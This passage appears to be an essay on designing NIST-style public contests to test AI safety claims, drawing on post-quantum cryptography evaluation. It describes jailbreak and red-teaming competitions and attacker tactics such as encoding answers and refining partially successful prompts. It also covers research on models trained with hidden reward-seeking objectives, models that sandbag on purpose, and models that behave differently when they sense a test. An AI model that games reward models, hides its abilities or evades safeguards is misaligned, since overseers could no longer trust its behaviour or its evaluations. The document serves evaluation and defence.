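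Users need working software as well as a sound specification, and the security definitions cover only the specification. The cr.yp.to blog describes three rounds of emergency patches to Kyber's reference software for timing attacks, a kind of side-channel attack. Most Kyber libraries have needed patches for one or more of these flaws. Cryptographers usually don't count such attacks as cryptanalysis of Kyber, so a report of no known break could be true while the software was leaking keys. CRYPTREC recommends ML-KEM for government systems only if programmers rigorously protect it against side-channel attacks.

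A claim can also mislead people about the number of targets. The blog describes an attack on FrodoKEM that collects 2^40 ciphertexts sent to one public key and decrypts one of them with a large but feasible amount of computation. The attack refuted an official security claim. FrodoKEM's designers renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and gave the old name to a revised scheme, so even in cryptography a name doesn't always refer to a fixed object.

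These omissions resemble a problem with AI claims, because in both fields a system can pass its stated test and still harm its users. However, a cryptographer can say exactly what the definition covers, and other researchers can then study what it leaves out, as they did with side-channel attacks during the contest.

### AI claims that a stranger could test

Developers can make some AI claims nearly as precise as cryptographic ones. In its first jailbreak trial, for example, Anthropic defined the system under test, the access attackers had and what counted as a successful attack. It could also have specified the amount of effort and the threshold for failure by claiming that nobody would find a universal jailbreak within 3,000 hours of trying. People would still have to judge whether each answer was complete, but they could agree on a marking guide beforehand.

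Claims about what an agent does with its tools can be even more precise. One example is the claim that an agent emails only addresses on an approved list. A short program can check this against the mail server's records, so an outsider could refute the claim in an afternoon. The claim would still leave out most of what people mean by safety, as a security definition leaves out timing attacks.

AISI has measured attackers' effort by the time an attack takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert work are a useful measure, but the result depends on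 who the experts are. A safeguard that takes one team ten hours to break might take another team ten minutes if it has just learned a new technique.

*A perspective on AI safety*, a short personal essay, suggests borrowing the structure of a cryptographic proof. Researchers would state a regularity they have observed in large models as an explicit assumption, specify a threat model and a security goal, and design a defence that provably meets the goal if the assumption is true. Attackers would test the assumption. When a defence failed, everyone could see whether the design or the assumption was at fault, which is often unclear after a jailbreak. The essay doesn't work through an example, and an assumption about how a model behaves might stop being true after the next round of training, whereas releasing a new version of Kyber doesn't change the hardness of learning with errors.

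### AI with mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should provide quantitative guarantees of safety, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate. The certificate could be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

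For an AI system that controls part of a power grid, the world model would contain the equations for how electricity flows through the network, and the specification might forbid any line from carrying more than its rated load. The verifier would have to show that no command the system can issue would overload a line. This would fill in most of the table's six parts. An attacker could refute the claim by finding a permitted command that overloads a line in the model, and anyone with a computer could check the result.

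Critics mostly doubt the first two parts, the model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a mathematical model. He thinks nobody can build an accurate enough model, or collect the data to run it, for the threats people worry about most. Engineers understand power grids well, but nobody has equations that predict how a stranger will use advice about viruses. The specification is just as hard for a general-purpose assistant, because no one can write down every harmful effect of a conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an outside filter with much less computing power than the AI model it guards cannot block every harmful request in general.

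Engineers can verify that some programs are safe, even though computer scientists have proved that no program can decide every question about other programs. A verifier may return "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and engineers can rewrite the system until the result is "safe". They already do this for some critical software. Guaranteeing something about everything the software touches is harder. Even a proof that a program leaks no secrets through timing depends on an accurate model of the chip it runs on, and Kyber's leaks show how easily people overlook such things.

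The proposal has attracted funding, including £59 million from the British research agency ARIA for a programme that Dalrymple led. The third part has become much easier since 2024. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write programs along with proofs that the programs met their specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language designed for such proofs and 27% in Lean. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Models may soon quickly produce proofs that would have taken specialists years.

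World models and specifications have improved far more slowly than the tools for producing proofs. An easily produced proof of the wrong statement is no more useful than one that took great effort, and a busy reviewer may be more likely to trust it. AISI wrote in December 2026 that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended. For now, formal verification suits narrow systems in well-understood settings, and perhaps the software that limits what a general-purpose model can do, but it cannot yet be applied to the model itself.

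### Can outsiders test a vague claim?

The record mostly supports the view that open testing is still useful without a formal statement of how an AI system should behave, but that people should conclude less when a system survives it. Nasr and colleagues and the entrants in Gray Swan's contest succeeded repeatedly, though nobody has a formal definition of a jailbreak. They needed only enough agreement to recognise a clear failure. For example, people can agree that a model has leaked someone's private data without agreeing on a definition of harm.

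Attacks can also lead to better definitions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older version of a widely used RSA standard by sending altered ciphertexts to a server and watching how it responded. Theorists had already defined security against this kind of attacker, but many designers had considered the danger unrealistic. Afterwards they took it much more seriously, and the security definition for ML-KEM lets the attacker request decryptions. AI developers who waited for a perfect definition before letting outsiders attack their systems would lose much of the evidence they need to write one.

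If a developer makes a safety claim without saying what would count as failure, the developer can respond to each successful attack by narrowing the claim, and no one can prove that the claim originally meant something broader. Agreeing on a few concrete failures in advance would prevent much of this, even if they covered only part of the claim.

The lack of a formal definition matters most when a system survives attack. If ML-KEM-512 withstands ten years of attack, people learn something about a fixed scheme under stated conditions that favour the attacker, whereas a month of failed attacks on a model shows that certain people, using certain tools, didn't make one version fail in ways the judges recognised. That may be good evidence about the same version facing similar attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about next month's version, or about a model that behaves differently when it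 doesn't detect a test.

A few claims can't even be refuted safely through open testing. To show conclusively that Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, someone would have to use it to develop a weapon, and no responsible organiser could invite outsiders to try that. Outsiders can still attack the safeguards with harmless substitute questions and criticise the published evidence.

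## What would a public contest for AI safety claims look like?

A developer that names concrete failures in advance has made a claim that outsiders can attack. A contest like NIST's needs several other parts, and nobody seems to have published a complete design for one that tests AI safety claims. Other people have proposed some of these parts, and the rest are inferences from NIST's rules.

| In NIST's contest | For an AI safety claim | Published proposal or inference? |
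|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone may submit a claim in a set form, and anyone may attack it | Inference |
| Complete package | The claim, the safeguard's design, the developer's own results and access to the system | Inference |
| Fixed specification | One combination of model, instructions and filters that stays available for a whole round | Inference |
| Security definition and category | A break condition, with the attacker's access and budget | Inference, though some AI contests have had most of it |
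| Challenge instance | A model with a deliberately planted flaw | Researchers have published studies of such models, but not as part of a contest like this |
| Official comments | Flaw reports in a standard form | Longpre and colleagues proposed this in 2025 |
| No equivalent | Records of failed attacks and the effort behind them | CIRG requested this for cryptography; extending it to AI safety is an inference |
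| Rounds with small changes | Rounds between which developers may adjust a safeguard but not replace it | Inference |
| Withdrawal | The developer retracts the claim, and the record stays public | Inference |
| Status report | A reasoned verdict on every claim | Inference |

### The call and the package

A call for AI safety claims would ask developers to restate sentences from their system cards so that an outsider could prove them wrong. NIST's completeness rule is probably the easiest part of its contest to copy. An organiser could refuse any claim that lacked a break condition, and wouldn't need to know whether the claim was true.

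Entries could take some of their vocabulary from a draft that NIST (2026) released in November, which classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An entry would have to state all three. CAESAR, a cipher contest announced in 2013, required designers to explain how someone could hide a weakness in their scheme, and to declare that they hadn't hidden one. A similar rule would be worth having in an AI contest, where developers could declare that nobody had trained the model on the contest's questions.

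Keeping the questions secret is safer than relying on a declaration. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that hides its test data from developers. The programme measures performance in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, but doesn't test safety claims.

### A version that stays the same

Attackers need a fixed target, but developers adjust their filters whenever they find a problem. During a contest, the developer could keep updating its public product while the organiser ran the old combination of model, instructions and filters for registered attackers only. This is possible, since Anthropic kept one version online for a week in 2025, but a round of several months would cost much more. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve part of this problem because outsiders can keep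 an exact copy of the model for years.

The break condition also has to stay fixed. If a developer narrows its claim after a successful attack, the original should count as broken and the narrower version should enter as a new claim.

### Recording the attacks that fail

NIST invites public comments on its AI guidance, as it does on its cryptographic candidates. Researchers at Princeton responded to one such invitation with their findings on how reliable AI agents are (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). Comments on the guidance concern advice on how to test, but a contest would need comments on particular systems, such as "this attack works on version 3 and took me two days".

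The contest would also need reports from people whose attempts failed. A contest platform can count messages automatically, as Gray Swan did in 2025. Gray Swan reported 4,951 successes in 76,228 conversations with one of Meta's Llama models, and 3,029 in 63,831 with OpenAI's o3-mini. It also warned that two models joined late and faced fewer attempts. Nobody has comparable figures for any of NIST's 69 candidates.

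Message counts are a poor measure of skill. A useful log would also record hours worked, money spent on computing, methods tried, and the instructions given to any AI assistant. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* similarly calls for tests that track which attacks real people find with different amounts of resources.

Attackers have little reason to fill in such a log when only the winner gets paid. OscarD (2026) points out in *AI safety prizes* that prizes discourage people from sharing failed ideas and useful tools, so rival teams repeat each other's work. The post suggests smaller prizes for partial results or promising failures if the team shares them. Organisers would have to check a sample of the logs, since a team could falsely claim to have spent 200 hours on failed attacks.

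### Rounds, withdrawal and verdicts

NIST's written rules for changes between rounds are strict. *Guidelines for submitting tweaks for 2nd round candidates* (Moody, 2019) gave teams about six weeks to submit a complete new package and a short document listing their changes. Merged schemes had to stay within what the two original teams had submitted.

The obvious way to change an AI safeguard is to retrain it on the attacks that beat it. An organiser could allow this but treat a new underlying model as a new entry. Even a little retraining can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected situations, so the organiser should then rerun all the old attacks, including those that failed, and restart the count of how long the claim has survived.

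Hardly anyone was using HAWK when its team withdrew it from the contest, but an AI developer could retract a claim and go on selling the product. An organiser should at least require the developer to correct the system card and leave the broken claim on the public list.

In its *Evaluation Criteria* (2017), NIST promised to make all its analysis results public, though Bernstein complains that it never explained how it weighed them. An AI contest could do better by giving every claim one of three verdicts: broken, survived a stated amount of effort to break it, or not seriously attacked. Many claims would probably get the last verdict, and without it readers would mistake them for successes. The contest would also do well to follow CAESAR, whose organisers based decisions on published analyses, expected designers to answer criticism in public, and warned that private lobbying could lead to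 disqualification.

### A worked entry

Suppose a company claims that its safeguard stops a model from answering 20 listed requests. Real questions about weapons would be too dangerous for a public contest. The organisers could instead write a manual for an imaginary machine, give it to the model, and have the company set up its safeguard to protect 20 procedures in it. Each procedure contains ten facts that nobody could know without the manual. The entry might look like this, with every number chosen only for illustration:

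| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | One model, one filter and one set of instructions, unchanged from 1 March to 31 May |
| Claim | No attacker within the budget can make the system reveal any of the 20 procedures |
| What attackers know | The 20 requests and the full design of the safeguard, but not the manual or the model's weights |
| What attackers may do | Send any messages in any number of conversations, and use any software, including other AI models |
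| Budget | 500 hours of work and $20,000 of computing, counting failed preparation |
| Success | One conversation reveals at least eight of a procedure's ten facts |
| Usefulness | The system answers at least 95% of 1,000 harmless questions about the machine |
| Developer's evidence | 3,000 random attempts, plus every known attack the company tried and what each cost |

The break condition would then read: "The organisers run a submitted attack 100 times in new conversations, changing the facts in the manual each time. If at least five runs succeed, the claim is broken."

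Five successes in 100 runs is a low bar, but an attack that works that often would need only about 20 tries on average to succeed. If the safeguard failed at random once in 1,000 attempts, luck alone would produce five or more successes in fewer than one in ten million 100-run tests. A short program can check each answer for the facts, so nobody has to judge whether the answer was harmful. Attackers may ask the model to encode its answers, as long as they submit the decoding program beforehand. The facts change with each run, so attackers can't hide them in that program.

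The usefulness requirement rules out a filter that blocks everything. The imaginary machine is the weakest part of the design, because a safeguard might protect a newly supplied manual much better, or much worse, than knowledge of biology that the model picked up throughout its training. A break would be strong evidence against the safeguard's design, but survival would be weaker evidence about how the safeguard handles real weapons questions.

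### What 3,000 failed attempts prove

For the random test, the company could publish a program that picks one of the 20 requests and a random wording, language and disguise for it. If none of 3,000 attempts succeeds, the company can divide 3 by the number of attempts, as before, and be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 failures in a million attempts, and a popular service handles a million messages quickly.

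The bound also requires the attempts to be independent. If the 3,000 attempts are small variations on 30 prompts, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts.

The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for weak points. Suppose one disguise in 10,000 gets past the safeguard every time. A test of 3,000 random attempts would miss it 74% of the time, and the company would truthfully report no failures. An attacker who found it could use it in every later conversation and post it online for others. Attackers also base each attempt on the ones before. If one wording gets half an answer and another gets a flat refusal, they work on the first.

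More random attempts would lower the bound for ordinary use but would hardly help against a skilled attacker. The status report should therefore give the bound from random attempts separately from the effort the best attackers made without success, which nobody can turn into a percentage.

### Models with planted flaws

NIST's challenge instances let attackers test their methods on a small problem with a known answer. The nearest AI equivalent is a model in which researchers have planted a flaw for others to find.

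In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when that made its answers worse. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams that knew nothing of this aim then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

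Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents the same problem in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

Other flaws are harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, one team trained some models to do badly on purpose in certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell these models from honest ones. Training a model on a single correct answer brought back its hidden ability, but this sometimes improved the honest models too, causing false alarms.

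The difficulty of finding a planted flaw also depends on how researchers plant it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models that together cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI investigator had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than with those that had learned it from examples. Natural flaws may be easier or harder to find than either kind.

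The public can take part in searches for hidden triggers in AI models. OscarD mentions a $50,000 contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find the trigger in an open-weight model.

Planted flaws could also show how good the searchers are, which would make a failed search worth more. Suppose a team finds 75% of planted flaws and raises no false alarms, and that a real model has a 20% chance of containing a similar flaw. If the team searches the model and finds nothing, that chance falls to

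(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 6%.

If the searcher finds only 13% of planted flaws, as Anthropic's single agent did, the chance falls only to 18%. The calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Even a rough detection rate would be more informative than a report that someone looked and found nothing, which is all that most failed attacks on NIST's candidates have produced.

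### Dangerous findings and secret models

A public contest could teach people how to misuse AI. Anthropic's research recommendations say that tests of a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons belong in secured laboratories, in coordination with governments. The contest can leave those tests out and have contestants attack safeguards on harmless topics, such as an imaginary machine. But a jailbreak that gets past those safeguards may also get a model to answer questions about a dangerous virus.

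In *Hack Post-Quantum Cryptography Now So That Bad Actors Don't Do It Later*, Parker and Vermeer (2022) proposed that NIST encrypt a harmless document with its chosen schemes and pay the first person to read it and explain how. They addressed a similar objection, that someone who found a flaw could sell it instead. They replied that a prize would mostly attract academics and hobbyists, and would give even a greedy finder a reason to report the flaw. If several people found the same flaw, only one of them would need to report it.

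This reply is weaker for AI, because one dishonest finder can use a jailbreak the day they find it. But a developer can often fix a filter within days, whereas banks and hospitals need years to replace their cryptography. A sensible rule would be to announce at once that a claim had failed, and to publish the attack method after the developer fixed the flaw or after 90 days, whichever came first.

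Developers also won't publish the weights of their best models. A contest about safeguards doesn't need them, since attackers can work from a written description and a connection to the system. Finding hidden aims is harder without them, as the fourth team in Marks's study discovered. The organiser could give a few vetted teams deeper access on its premises. NIST's *Announcement* describes an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined to study ways of testing AI systems whose models or data must stay confidential, which may lead to better methods.

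### Slow contests and fast releases

When NIST accepted the 40 signature schemes in 2023, it expected the evaluation to take several years. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after Opus 5.5, so a contest on NIST's timetable would finish evaluating models after they were no longer in use.

Developers usually keep the basic design of a safeguard for longer than they keep a model, so a contest could test the design in rounds of about three months. AI attackers would make such short rounds more practical, since one needed only 60 hours to break HAWK. But a short contest would miss some flaws. Rainbow and SIKE both lasted more than four years before they were broken, so they would have passed a three-month test. Claims should therefore stay open to attack after the formal round ends, and the organiser should be willing to reverse a verdict. The organisers of eSTREAM, a European contest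 for stream ciphers, removed a broken cipher from their recommended list five months after choosing it.

NIST could also refuse to standardise a broken scheme. An AI contest would often examine products that millions of people already use, and its organiser couldn't take them off the market. The organiser would have less power than NIST, but testing would still be worthwhile because criminals attack these products anyway, and a contest would give other people a reason to report what they find.

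### Why would anyone enter?

Designers entered NIST's contest because a winning design would become a world standard. An AI developer that enters a safety claim risks a public failure and gains little except a reputation for honesty. Few developers would volunteer unless someone offered them a further incentive.

Government purchasing might give AI developers a reason to enter such a contest. According to NIST, its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluating AI systems before purchase. Nobody has announced a plan to favour products whose safety claims have survived public attack, but an agency could do so without a new law banning other products. Insurers could ask for the same evidence.

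Attackers would need rewards as well. OscarD thinks prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily verify the solution, and jailbreaks of the imaginary machine fit that description fairly well. Austin, a commenter on the post, warns that people who like prizes give too much weight to the prize money and too little to the work of finding entrants. Many good attackers are academics, who might care more about a publication. Organisers could therefore publish each verified break as a short paper under the attacker's name, since journals and conferences seldom publish the break of a single defence.

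### Who decides whether a claim failed?

A program can mark the worked entry, but broader claims need judges. If a contest received hundreds of reports a week, organisers would be tempted to use AI models for judging too.

So far, models have done poorly at judging AI safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better proposal in each of 92 expert-labelled pairs. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. If 60% means 55 correct out of 92, someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and the chance that the best of several coin-flippers would do so is higher. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

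Checking an attack is probably easier than judging a research proposal, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a contest. But if people disagree with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, a single expert shouldn't decide whether a company's claim has failed. At first, the organiser could accept only claims that a program or a detailed marking guide can settle. For the remaining disputes, it could appoint several judges who don't know which company made the system, and publish their votes and reasons.

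### Who could run it?

NIST has the right experience and its own AI centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, the current administration's term for AI in general. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) quotes a software industry group that called the centre "the right institutional home within government" for this work.

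Much of the centre's published work is advice on testing. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026. It is inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI increases what people can do. The uplift draft could eventually make claims like the one about CB-2 more precise. The centre has also published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a report on the statistics of AI tests.

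NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the closest thing to a contest, a public competition that the centre ran with Gray Swan and other partners. So the centre knows how to organise public attacks, but its list of publications up to November 2026 includes no call for developers to submit safety claims and no status report on which claims have survived.

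The centre's mission may explain why. It is supposed to be the industry's main contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it might hesitate to announce that an American company's safety claim had failed.

International bodies have not covered the two main purposes of a contest, which are attacking safeguards and interpreting the results. The guide to good practice issued by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing institutes, leaves out both.

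A new body might be more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by voluntary company fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Assigning the auditors would stop developers from choosing friendly ones. The proposal concerns audits, but the same body could appoint a contest's judges and collect the prize money. It would need Congress to act, and the proposal raises the concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

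A private company such as Gray Swan could start much sooner, but it might agree to keep models anonymous. Seven models in Gray Swan's 2025 results were unnamed at their developers' request, and nobody can hold a company to a claim about an unnamed model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A contest that passed models after a few weak attacks would have the same effect.

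The most practical arrangement may be for a public body to write the rules and publish the verdicts, while a company with a working platform handles the attacks. They could start with open-weight models and their safeguards, because they wouldn't need any developer's permission to keep a fixed copy.

### Which claims suit a contest best?

Claims about safeguards suit a contest best because people can recognise a clear failure, harmless topics can stand in for dangerous ones, and attackers have already broken such systems in public.

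Claims about how often a model misbehaves come second. They work well when a program can check the behaviour, such as whether an agent emails only approved addresses. Random trials can then put an upper limit on the rate. But a model may behave better when a trial looks like a test. Contest entrants will also look for the worst case, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

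Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability rank third. Claims about weapons are too dangerous to test in public, but entrants could safely test some other abilities, such as carrying out a long research project. If entrants failed to get the model to show an ability, that would prove little, because someone with a better method or more computing time might succeed.

Claims about overall risk are the least suited to a contest, because no single attack could show that "low" is wrong. A developer could still submit individual steps of its argument for testing. For example, Anthropic's August risk report says that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Outsiders could test this by planting such misalignment in a copy of the model, mixing it with unaltered copies, and counting how often Anthropic's usual checks identified the altered copy.
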